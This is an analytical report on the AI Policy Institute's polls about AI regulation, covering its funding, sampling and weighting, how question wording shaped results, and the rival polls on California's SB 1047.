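# The AI Policy Institute's polls on AI regulation and the disputes over their methods

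## Who runs the polls, who pays for them and how they are made

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US non-profit group that polls Americans about artificial intelligence and argues for government rules on it. Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur who had co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, founded the group, which launched in August 2023. Majorities in its polls regularly favour slower development and mandatory safety rules, and AIPI presents these results to members of Congress and reporters as evidence of what voters want. Critics object that the questions are leading. Some also object to the funding of AI safety groups in general, which they trace to a small circle of donors who favour regulation.

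The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) said from the start that it meant to shape public opinion as well as measure it. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it complained that most people in the field either had a stake in advancing AI or were academics, and that nobody was there "to both gauge and shape public opinion". It planned to use polls to win standing with lawmakers as an expert on the subject, and its mission was to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI reasoned that politicians follow voters, and that most voters (on its own figures) wanted a slowdown. But AI mattered little to voters compared with other issues, so lawmakers would not feel pressure to act unless somebody applied it.

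The same release describes AIPI's core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and is looking for regulation. That is an odd mission for a pollster, since it sets the finding in advance. AIPI plainly hoped for that result, but this does not mean its findings are false.

The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI's) later descriptions of itself vary with the audience. Its donation page, *Help us Advocate for Government Action on AI*, calls it a "donor-supported research and advocacy think tank". Its current "about" page calls it an "independent research organization", and lobbying belongs to a separate non-profit, the AI Policy Network, which Colson also founded and directs. The separation matters legally because AIPI is a 501(c)(3), a class of US charity that may lobby only within limits. In practice the two work closely together. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026),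 a release on polls in contested states and districts, ends with a joint description of both.

### The money

Colson has described AIPI's first donors only by industry. He told Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that anonymous people from tech and finance had funded AIPI initially and that it was still raising money. By then, two months after its launch, AIPI had met with about two dozen lawmakers.

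The record of AIPI's funding is firmer from 2024, when it appears among the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on catastrophic risk from AI. Outside evaluators estimate how much each further dollar to an applicant would achieve. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed no grant to AIPI for the second half of that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $142,000 for AIPI, all recommended by a three-person panel focused on freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000, more than eleven times as much and the second-largest amount on the list. The main panel of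 evaluators accounted for more than half of it. The total includes an early grant of $200,000, which the fund deducts from the final award. Tallinn is the source of all the money in both years.

AIPI states on its fundraising page that it received "approximately $2.3M" from the fund over twelve months, but the two grants it itemises there, $200,000 and $1.435 million, total $1.635 million, which matches the fund's figure exactly. AIPI does not explain the other $665,000 or so on the page. Perhaps it meant the larger number to include gifts from individuals, although the same sentence mentions those separately.

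On either figure, AIPI depends heavily on Tallinn. It spent $1.12 million in 2025, less than he awarded it that year. For 2026 it set a base budget of $3.87 million, with about 55% for core staff and about a quarter for polling, research and events. It was seeking donations to cover the shortfall. On its page for prospective donors, AIPI said that more than 30 members of Congress had publicly engaged with the more extreme risks from AI without dismissing them, and it claimed "substantial credit" for a good part of that change. AIPI's polls measure public concern, but on the same page it defines success as a large rise in awareness of very advanced AI in Congress and among the public.

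Tallinn also funds groups that lobby. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill on which AIPI polled in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,621,000 for the Action Fund in 2024 and $772,000 in 2025. Tallinn thus supported both a sponsor of the bill and the group whose polls showed it to be popular. But most of AIPI's $142,000 may have come too late to pay for those polls, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund held its 2024 round in the second half of the year and the governor vetoed the bill in September.

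Critics of AI safety groups have used donations like these to make a much broader accusation. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that public distrust of AI came from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the accusation and the research Sacks relied on, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its main causes. Her list includes Tallinn, along with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange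 FTX. She puts their joint spending above $1 billion and calls the result a top-down movement with no grassroots.

Neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt names AIPI in Roytburg's report. Tallinn connects AIPI to the network they describe, but Weiss-Blatt identifies Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, as by far its largest donor. AIPI's fundraising page lists no grant from Open Philanthropy. AIPI is also a small part of the network. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, more than 350 times what AIPI spent.

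Matsakis names AIPI, but her criticism is milder. She places it in the same ideological tradition as the groups that effective altruists fund, whose main concern is that AI might displace humans as the most powerful entities on the planet, and she thinks lawmakers need to hear from people outside that tradition. Colson once co-directed a project to start effective altruist student groups at every college, though by 2023 he was keeping his distance from the movement. Neither her criticism nor his background bears on whether AIPI's polls are accurate.

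Neither, on inspection, does the charge that Sacks makes. His evidence is itself a poll result: 83% of respondents in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, against 39% in the United States. He takes the American figure as a true reading of what Americans think and blames "propaganda money" for it. But if a campaign had really turned the public against AI, an honest poll would find a public that had turned against AI. A critic may hold that donors manufactured the distrust, or that pollsters exaggerate it by slanting their questions, and the evidence for one of these does little for the other. (The comparison with China is weak support even for the first, since the two countries differ in a great many things besides the budgets of American non-profits.)

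Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, defended the donors, telling Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Likewise, a funder's interest in a poll's result doesn't make the result wrong. It is a good reason to read the questions closely, ask which results the group chose to publicise and look for other polls on the same point, but the poll should then be judged on its questions. The same applies to polls paid for by industry groups, such as those on SB 1047. Both sides also spend money on campaigns. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused political committees in the 2026 midterm elections at $27.9 million on the industry-friendly side and $44.4 million on the side of safety groups and populists. That money didn't go into surveys, but it gives an idea of the stakes for anyone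 who can show that voters agree with them.

Adelstein also said that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, and are not the ones the billionaires talk about. AIPI announced at its launch that it would focus on catastrophe and extinction. If Adelstein is right, even widespread general unease about AI is weak evidence of support for AIPI's particular priorities, and much depends on exactly what respondents were asked.

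### From a web panel to a percentage

AIPI hired an established firm, YouGov, to run its launch survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023 and another of 1,118 that September (AI Policy Institute, 2023). By December, AIPI had conducted a survey itself, in a single day, according to its *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, which mentions no outside firm. The report calls the 1,222 respondents both "U.S. adults" and "voters", which are different populations. Later polls used unnamed "web panels". In June 2026 AIPI named a supplier, Cint Exchange, a marketplace where researchers buy access to survey-takers. AIPI wrote and administered that poll's questionnaire, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

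The change is in who runs the survey and how much adjustment the raw answers need, not a move from random samples to volunteers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that its respondents also come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys online, usually for a small reward.

In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels filled in the questionnaire over two days. It included attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who click without reading. AIPI kept the respondents who failed these checks but gave their answers less weight. It then weighted the whole sample to match the electorate on gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. If, for instance, people without a degree made up 60% of voters but only half of respondents, each of them would count as 1.2 people and each graduate as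 0.8. Weighting on five traits at once uses the same principle but takes more complex arithmetic.

The end product of a poll is a topline, which lists the questions word for word with the overall percentages. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) briefly describes the sample and the weighting, then gives the answers for everyone and for Democrats, Republicans and independents separately. Claims about the polls are best checked against this document, since AIPI's summaries are not always reliable. The opening lines of its launch release put the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83%, but the list of findings below puts it at 86%. AIPI's home page reports that 82% prefer slower development, while the launch release reported 72%, with 8% on the other side in both.

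Every topline also includes a margin of error. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin on a result near 50% is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which gives ±3.1 percentage points for 1,007 people. AIPI reports ±4.2 because weighting makes some people count for more than others, so the result depends on fewer of them. A random sample of about 540 people would have the same margin, since (0.98 ÷ 0.042)² is about 540.

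A YouGov survey that AIPI had no part in can be used to check this reasoning. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) reports 1,000 respondents with weights from 0.162 to 6.507, so the heaviest counted about forty times as much as the lightest. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.599. The design effect, which measures the loss of precision from weighting, is usually approximated as one plus the square of that deviation, or 1.36 here. Dividing 1,000 by 1.36 gives about 736 effective respondents and therefore a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points, which matches the one YouGov printed.

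The same calculation for AIPI's other polls shows a pattern. One of them, *AIPI Survey*, is dated 3 May with no year, but its weighting to the 2020 election suggests it is from 2024.

| Fieldwork | Who ran it | Respondents | Reported margin | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| September 2023 | YouGov | 1,118 | ±3.2 | about 940 |
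| December 2023 | AIPI | 1,222 | ±4.2 | about 540 |
| May, probably 2024 | AIPI, unnamed web panels | 1,053 | ±4.9 | about 400 |
| February 2026, eight states | AIPI, unnamed web panels | 3,969 | ±2.1 | about 2,180 |
| June 2026 | AIPI, Cint panels | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 540 |

When YouGov ran the polls, the effective sample size after weighting was more than four fifths of the nominal size. Afterwards it was between roughly two fifths and just over half. The most likely explanation is that the raw samples from the newer panels resembled the electorate less and needed heavier correction, although the margins of error may also have been calculated differently. A survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel, had a design effect of 1.67, not far below the figure of about 1.85 for AIPI's June poll. An error of four points also makes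 little difference to a majority of 70% or 80%. The loss of precision matters more for subgroups. The smallest groups AIPI publishes have about 200 people, and if weighting reduces precision as much there as in the full sample, their margin of error is above nine points.

All of this covers only error due to chance, and the formula assumes that respondents were drawn at random. Members of an opt-in web panel volunteer, and weighting can correct for their age or past vote but not for whatever else makes a person join. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, avoids this problem by picking US home addresses at random from a list and writing to them by post. This produces a probability sample, which has its own weaknesses. For a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members it approached took part, but the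 response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it.

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A: Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of Pew's methods, says that opt-in polls, which rely on volunteers, attract bogus respondents. These people race through surveys for the money, and some now use AI to do it at scale. They tend to pick the positive answer, "yes" or "approve", whatever the question, and news organisations have had to retract stories as a result. The errors are worst for young adults and for rare traits or beliefs, such as support for political violence. But Kennedy says an opt-in sample and a random one may give similar results when a poll only has to measure what adults as a whole think on a topic.

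AIPI's headline figures are mostly of the kind that opt-in panels can get roughly right. Its figures for voters under 35 deserve more suspicion, and so do its questions on which "agree" or "support" is the answer AIPI hopes for, because careless respondents inflate those totals. A forced choice between two stated positions gives such respondents no "yes" to click. AIPI used that format for most of its policy questions in June 2026, but it asked people to agree or disagree with the proposal that got the most support, a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

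In defence of its panels, AIPI reports that it paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and the same target population, and that the results "tracked closely". AIPI's 2026 report does not include the paired figures, and a comparison from 2023 can show little about the respondents Cint supplied three years later. Still, it was the right test of whether the panel distorts the answers. It could not have detected leading questions, because the identical wording would have led both samples the same way.

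## What the national polls asked and found

In its national polls, AIPI has found more support than opposition for almost every AI rule it described to voters. The size of the lead depends heavily on the wording. In one poll, the same people answered two questions about slowing AI down, and the results were 33 points apart.

The AI Policy Institute's launch poll in July 2023 set the pattern for its later polls. In its release, the institute reported that 72% wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster, that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, and that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that its author updated until January 2024, includes the answers behind these headlines, and some of the answers are milder than the headlines.

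Asked how likely it was that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 28% of respondents chose "extremely likely", 25% "very", 33% "somewhat" and 7% "not at all". The release counted the first three answers as belief in a catastrophe, including "somewhat likely", the most common answer. Its opening lines give the total as 83%, which looks like a mistake, since the three add up to 86%. Only 53% thought a catastrophe very or extremely likely.

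The poll asked respondents how concerned they were about a threat to human existence. The 76% combines those who were extremely (24%), very (19%) and somewhat (33%) concerned. It measures concern rather than belief, and people can be somewhat concerned about things they think improbable, such as a fire at home.

### Asking about pace

AIPI asked about the speed of AI development in three ways in that first poll, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). It repeated the first wording in the poll dated 3 May, probably 2024, and added a blunter question.

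| Poll | Wording | Slower | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Agree or disagree: it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| July 2023 | "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", or "more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72% | 12% |
| July 2023 | "We should go slowly and deliberately", or "We should speed up development", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
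| May, probably 2024 | Agree or disagree: the "stopped or significantly slowed" statement again | 50% | 33% |
| May, probably 2024 | Progress should "be going faster" or "be going slower", with no other answer | 83% | 17% |

Support falls as the proposal gets more drastic, and it is lowest for the statement that mentions stopping AI progress. Supporting "go slowly and deliberately" need not mean wanting any change, since a voter who is happy with the present pace may well think it deliberate. "Deliberately" also has positive connotations, so few people will argue for haste instead.

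None of these questions let respondents choose the present pace. When the polling firm Public First offered that option in March 2023, 39% chose it and 33% wanted a slowdown. The May question did not allow "not sure", so people who were content or undecided had to pick a side. The AI Policy Institute's figures for independents show how much this matters. Only 35% agreed that stopping or significantly slowing AI would be good, and 43% disagreed, yet 80% picked "slower" when the only alternative was "faster".

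AIPI's launch release mixed results from two questions, pairing 72% support from the second wording with 8% opposition from the third. The correct opposition figure was 12%. The AI Policy Institute home page gives 82% to 8%, and both figures come from the same question, but it describes the result as a preference for "slowing down", a phrase from the question with the lower result. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* described it the same way. A fair summary of the first poll is that between six and eight in ten voters leaned towards caution, and about half (49% to 25%) backed a legally enforced pause on advanced research.

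### Licences, liability and rivals

The AI Policy Institute reported from the same July poll that 64% supported, and 13% opposed, a policy combining licences for organisations that produce advanced models, safety evaluations of the models and audits by independent experts. Because the poll asked about these measures together, voters could not register support for audits without licences. A requirement that developers show a model is safe before releasing it had similar support, with 65% in favour and 11% opposed.

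Liability had even more support in September 2023, when the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* found that 73% of respondents thought AI companies should be liable for harms from their technology and 11% did not. Three months later, the institute asked about an actual case, in which people had used Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make fake pornographic images of real people. In that poll, 53% favored holding the company liable and 26% favored holding only the makers of the images responsible. Support for company liability was thus 20 points lower when respondents could blame someone else, as they nearly always could in cases under a real liability law.

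Respondents to the December poll also received a description of the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and testing requirements for the general-purpose models behind them. After the description, 48% favoured passing the Act and 13% opposed it. AIPI called this support "by nearly a 4:1 margin", which is correct but leaves out the nearly four in ten who took neither side. In a further question, 64% agreed that the United States needed similar rules that put safety before speed.

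In 2024, AIPI's polls turned to choices between overall approaches to AI policy. *New Poll* surveyed 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June and described four approaches, from a pause to free development. It reported that 80% preferred safety mandates with a government board to certify new models, while 24% preferred letting companies regulate themselves. Those shares total 104%, so they cannot come from a single choice among the four options, although the release describes a question that "forced voters to choose". Respondents probably rated or ranked each approach separately, in which case some approved of both.

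Later that month AIPI asked respondents to choose between caution and racing other countries. Time reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so the question did not really make respondents who worried about China choose between caution and national security.

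AIPI also linked policies to well-known people. AI Policy Institute's *Media*, its list of releases, includes a poll on policy under the Trump administration in which 62% backed Elon Musk's "balanced approach" and 11% backed venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's hands-off approach. AIPI summarized Musk's approach as building AI infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks, so it offered his supporters both growth and safety. It is hard to know how much of the 62% support was for the policy and how much was for Musk.

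The most clearly slanted question in these polls concerns AIPI's own priorities. In May it asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" such as misinformation and bias, or on "more dangerous but unknown threats" in the future. Respondents chose the second by 53% to 19%. Many people who work on bias would deny that it is the weaker threat, but the question describes it that way, so the result is poor evidence that voters share AIPI's focus on catastrophe.

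### The June 2026 poll

For its June 2026 poll, AIPI wrote three broad policies and presented them to respondents two at a time. Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for illegal activity, and model makers would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers of advanced AI would have to meet safety and security standards. The third policy, a ban, would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

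Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was thus 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative, and quoting only the first figure would badly misstate what voters wanted. The AI Policy Institute interpreted the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

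Data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, gave a similar result. Offered a local data centre with no AI-specific rules or no new data centres at all, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the data centre came with guardrails on its AI systems, 38% still chose the ban, in identical words, and 47% the regulated centre. About a fifth of voters, then, wanted a ban only when the alternative was no rules. (The guardrails also included help for displaced workers, so safety rules alone may not have moved all of them.)

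AIPI's list of releases describes this result as "majority support" for the data centre "once safety guardrails are attached", but 47% is not a majority. The 73% that AIPI also reports comes from a third question, in which both options allowed the data centre and people who wanted none could only answer "not sure". Based on that question, the June report describes 72% of Democrats as accepting a local data centre with guardrails, although Democrats split 44% to 44% when they could refuse one.

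AIPI had asked about the three AI pairings before, in a January 2025 poll of 1,228 respondents. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* reports that they preferred standards to no regulation by 73% to 7%, standards to a ban by 58% to 20%, and a ban to no regulation by 48% to 18%. By June 2026, the leading option in each pairing had gained support while the other stayed within a point of its old share, so the gains came from people who had been unsure. More people may have formed an opinion over those 17 months, but AIPI had also changed the standards option. The 2025 version let companies release a model only after a government board had certified it, while the newer version has no board and is easier to support. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports an early 2026 poll of 2,830 likely voters in closely contested House districts, who preferred guardrails to no regulation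 by 81% to 8%.

The June poll also approached federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Question, June 2026 | For oversight | Other side | Case against oversight in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Faster innovation, staying ahead of foreign competitors |
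| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal safety review process | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, government control of products |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence over companies, slower development |

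### Testing the charge of leading questions

The highest figure in this table comes from the question most open to the charge of one-sided wording. In the standards option, respondents read that guardrails would prevent AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". The no-regulation option included a drawback but no reason to favor it, such as cheaper products or a faster pace than China's.

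AIPI claims in its report that the survey's central questions carried "the counterargument attached", and that it paired most policy options with their strongest objection. But the three central pairings in the topline contain no objections to any option. Perhaps AIPI counts the rival policy as the objection, but that would be a loose use of the word.

The method section also describes "split-sample experiments", in which random groups of respondents get different wordings of a question. The AI Policy Institute topline shows a reduced number of respondents for only two questions, on past vote and party leaning, so all respondents seem to have answered all eight oversight questions, six of them in a row. If they saw the questions in the printed order, they had read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI before they chose between a ban and no regulation. Reading such a statement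 can shift later answers, and splitting the sample would have avoided much of the problem.

Still, the charge explains less than critics need it to. Six of the eight questions did state a case against oversight, and support in those averaged 66%. The January 2025 poll allows a closer comparison, because AIPI asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards twice. With only a short description, which mentioned theft by foreign adversaries, 68% were in favour and 9% against. After arguments from both sides it was 64% to 15%. The arguments cut the lead from 59 points to 49, a real effect but nowhere near enough to reverse the result. (The same people answered both questions, and some may have wanted to stay consistent.)

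A stronger objection may reduce support more. AIPI's June question on shared international safety standards included a warning that foreign governments could gain influence over US companies while China continued without restrictions. Support was 55% to 26% overall and just under half among Republicans. This question concerned a different policy, so the wording can't fully explain the lower support, but AIPI did give respondents a serious argument against a measure it favors.

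The most popular items in June were three agree-or-disagree statements. On a "guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Respondents also agreed, by 84% to 7%, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. They agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

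Questions in this form are open to acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pollsters usually check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, which AIPI did not do. Its May poll allows a rough check because it included the statement that it does not matter to the respondent whether AI generated what they read or watch. 24% agreed and 66% disagreed, so most respondents were not agreeing with everything.

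Suppose all of those 24% agreed regardless of what the statement said. Without them, the share who agreed in May that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry falls from 73% to 64% (49 of the remaining 76), which is still a majority. Support for stopping or significantly slowing AI falls from 50% to 34%, with 43% opposed, so it is no longer ahead. Support for the off switch, which was 86% to 6% in June, falls only to 82%. This estimate is crude, because people agree more readily when they have no settled view and the June respondents came from another sample, but acquiescence alone is unlikely to explain the off switch result.

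A bigger weakness is that the question mentions no downside to requiring an off switch. AIPI acknowledges in its report that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem and that the item specified no mechanism. If nobody can yet guarantee an off switch, requiring one could mean not building the most powerful systems at all. That is close to the ban, which only 21% preferred when standards were the alternative, so most of the 86% probably had something much less restrictive in mind.

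AIPI deserves credit for using forced choices elsewhere in the poll and for publishing its questions in full, which lets readers correct its summaries. For example, its report says every oversight measure it tested got more than 65% support among Republicans, but in the topline results 62% of them chose required review and 61% chose government-led standards. The report calls the 11-point gap on export controls the widest between the parties, but the gap on choosing a ban over no regulation was 17 points. On state laws, AIPI adds the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress acts to the 20% who would let them set their own rules, and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could as easily add the 50% to the 16% who would bar state regulation now, and report that 66% would accept an end to state rules once a federal law passed.

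In the web version of the report, the AI Policy Institute concedes that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." This is especially true of the 78% figure. The lowest of the eight results, 59% to 23%, is a safer basis for claims about how many voters want federal oversight.

### Three in four for a voluntary pledge

After President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, AIPI reported that three in four likely voters supported it. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" as a summary of its terms for the companies.

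In June, only 22% had preferred voluntary review to required review. The two results are compatible, because a voter can support a pledge as better than nothing, or better than whatever they imagine would happen otherwise, and still prefer a law. If both polls describe the same electorate, at least 40% of voters must hold both views, the minimum overlap between 75% and 65%. A company could cite the support for a pledge against legislation and AIPI could cite the June result in favour of it, but voters compared the two options only in the June poll.

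Party loyalty probably raised support for the accord as well, because Trump had signed it. AIPI found 88% of Republicans in favour, 72% of independents and 60% of Democrats. The 28-point gap between Republicans and Democrats was much wider than the gap on any AI question in the June poll.

Other proposals that AIPI tested one at a time in 2026 drew similar levels of support. Whistleblower protection for AI workers had 69% support, a permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing office had 64%, and two bills on chip exports had 66% and 63% in the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. Few voters can have known much about any of these proposals beforehand. The similar figures suggest that many respondents were reacting to the general idea of making AI safer. A lawmaker with time for only one of the bills would learn little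 from these figures about which to choose.

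## One California bill polled in different words

In 2024 supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, polled voters about it in very different words. Support ranged from 28% to 78%.

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to protect such a model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. They would also have had to assess before release whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney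 general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Two of the bill's official sponsors commissioned polls. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, commissioned *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov poll, in September. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) presents a poll that his firm, Bold Decision, conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill.

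AIPI polled Californians on the bill four times. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the full questions from the July poll. AIPI published its early August poll as a press release, and the journalist Garrison Lovely reported the late August result in The American Prospect. AIPI wrote the questions for the last poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with a critic of the bill.

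| Sponsor and 2024 dates | Sample | What respondents were told | Support–oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests, safeguards against catastrophe; no opposing case | 77% support |
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests, liability for catastrophic harm; both sides' arguments | 59–20 |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Wording not quoted in the release | 65–25 |
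| California Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | New agency, fines on startups, companies leaving; no case in favour | 28–46 |
| AIPI, late August | Statewide, size not reported | Same description of the bill as in July | 70% support |
| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same description as in May; no opposing case | 78–12 |
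| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Fuller description; both sides' arguments | 62–25 |

Neither timing nor chance can account for the Chamber's result. The Chamber polled from a Friday to the following Monday, starting four days after AIPI's early August poll ended. It found support 37 points lower than AIPI had, while chance would explain a difference of about six points. AIPI found support at 70% by the end of the month, and Californians presumably did not turn against the bill and back again that quickly.

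Chance can explain the apparent rise in support in AIPI's own polls, from 59% in July to 65% in early August. The margins of error were ±5.2 and ±4.9 points. For two separate samples, the margin on the difference is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, which is larger than the six-point rise. Opposition also rose by five points, so the bill's lead grew only from 39 points to 40. The share taking neither side changed more, falling from about 22% to 10%.

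The 11-point rise from July to late August would be too big to be chance if the last poll had a similar margin of error, but it is hard to say what about the bill people had come to like more. In early August the AI Policy Institute had reported that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and 16% wanted to remove it. Colson said that voters rejected its removal and other changes sought by AI companies. Lawmakers removed the division in mid-August, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported, and support in AIPI's next poll was, if anything, higher. AIPI's short description of the bill, the same in July and late August, didn't mention the division, so respondents couldn't tell from it that the division had been removed.

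### The Chamber's words and AIPI's

The Chamber and AIPI raised some of the same objections to the bill. They differed in what they presented as fact.

| | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI, July |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Requires developers of advanced AI to "conduct safety tests" |
| Who pays, and for what | "small startup companies" that don't implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Developers whose models "cause catastrophic harm" without "appropriate precautions" |
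| Case for the bill | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons, so developers must take precautions |
| Case against the bill | Companies may leave, taking investment and jobs | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, small and open-source developers hit hardest |

The Chamber was right that the bill would create a new agency. The 3 July version, which was current during the Chamber's fieldwork, created the Frontier Model Division under a state board. The division would mainly review developers' certifications, publish guidance and update the definition of a covered model. Developers had to consider its guidance, but it would not determine how they built AI, and the bill did not cover most AI models. By the time the Chamber promoted its poll on 28 August, the bill no longer included the division, though it kept the board.

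The phrase "tens of millions of dollars in fines" also had a basis, since the maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million in computing power was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. But the wording had "small startup companies" paying these fines, and a company that can spend $100 million on training one model is not small. According to The American Prospect, that was more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. The July text also covered companies that fine-tuned one of these models (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold, that would cost about $30 million, still far more than most startups could afford.

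The fines would have been for breaking duties set out in the law, not for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and the attorney general would have had to win them in a civil action. But AIPI's description of the penalties was too mild. AIPI mentioned liability only where a model caused catastrophic harm and its developer had failed to take precautions, a rule that few people would oppose. The July text allowed financial penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Lawmakers later added a requirement of harm or an imminent threat. AIPI also left out the new regulator, the audits and the certification under penalty of perjury.

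Denise Davis, defending the poll for the Chamber, told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the text on financial penalties. That text supports the size of the fines but not the Chamber's account of who would pay them. The bill does mention startups, in a passage on ensuring that they and academic researchers, not just large companies, have access to computing power. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the question a manipulative push poll that "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, whereas the Chamber conducted a real survey with a badly slanted question. Wiener had an obvious interest in discrediting the poll, but the bill's text supports him on which companies it covered. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the bill's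 coverage among several points that opponents had misrepresented.

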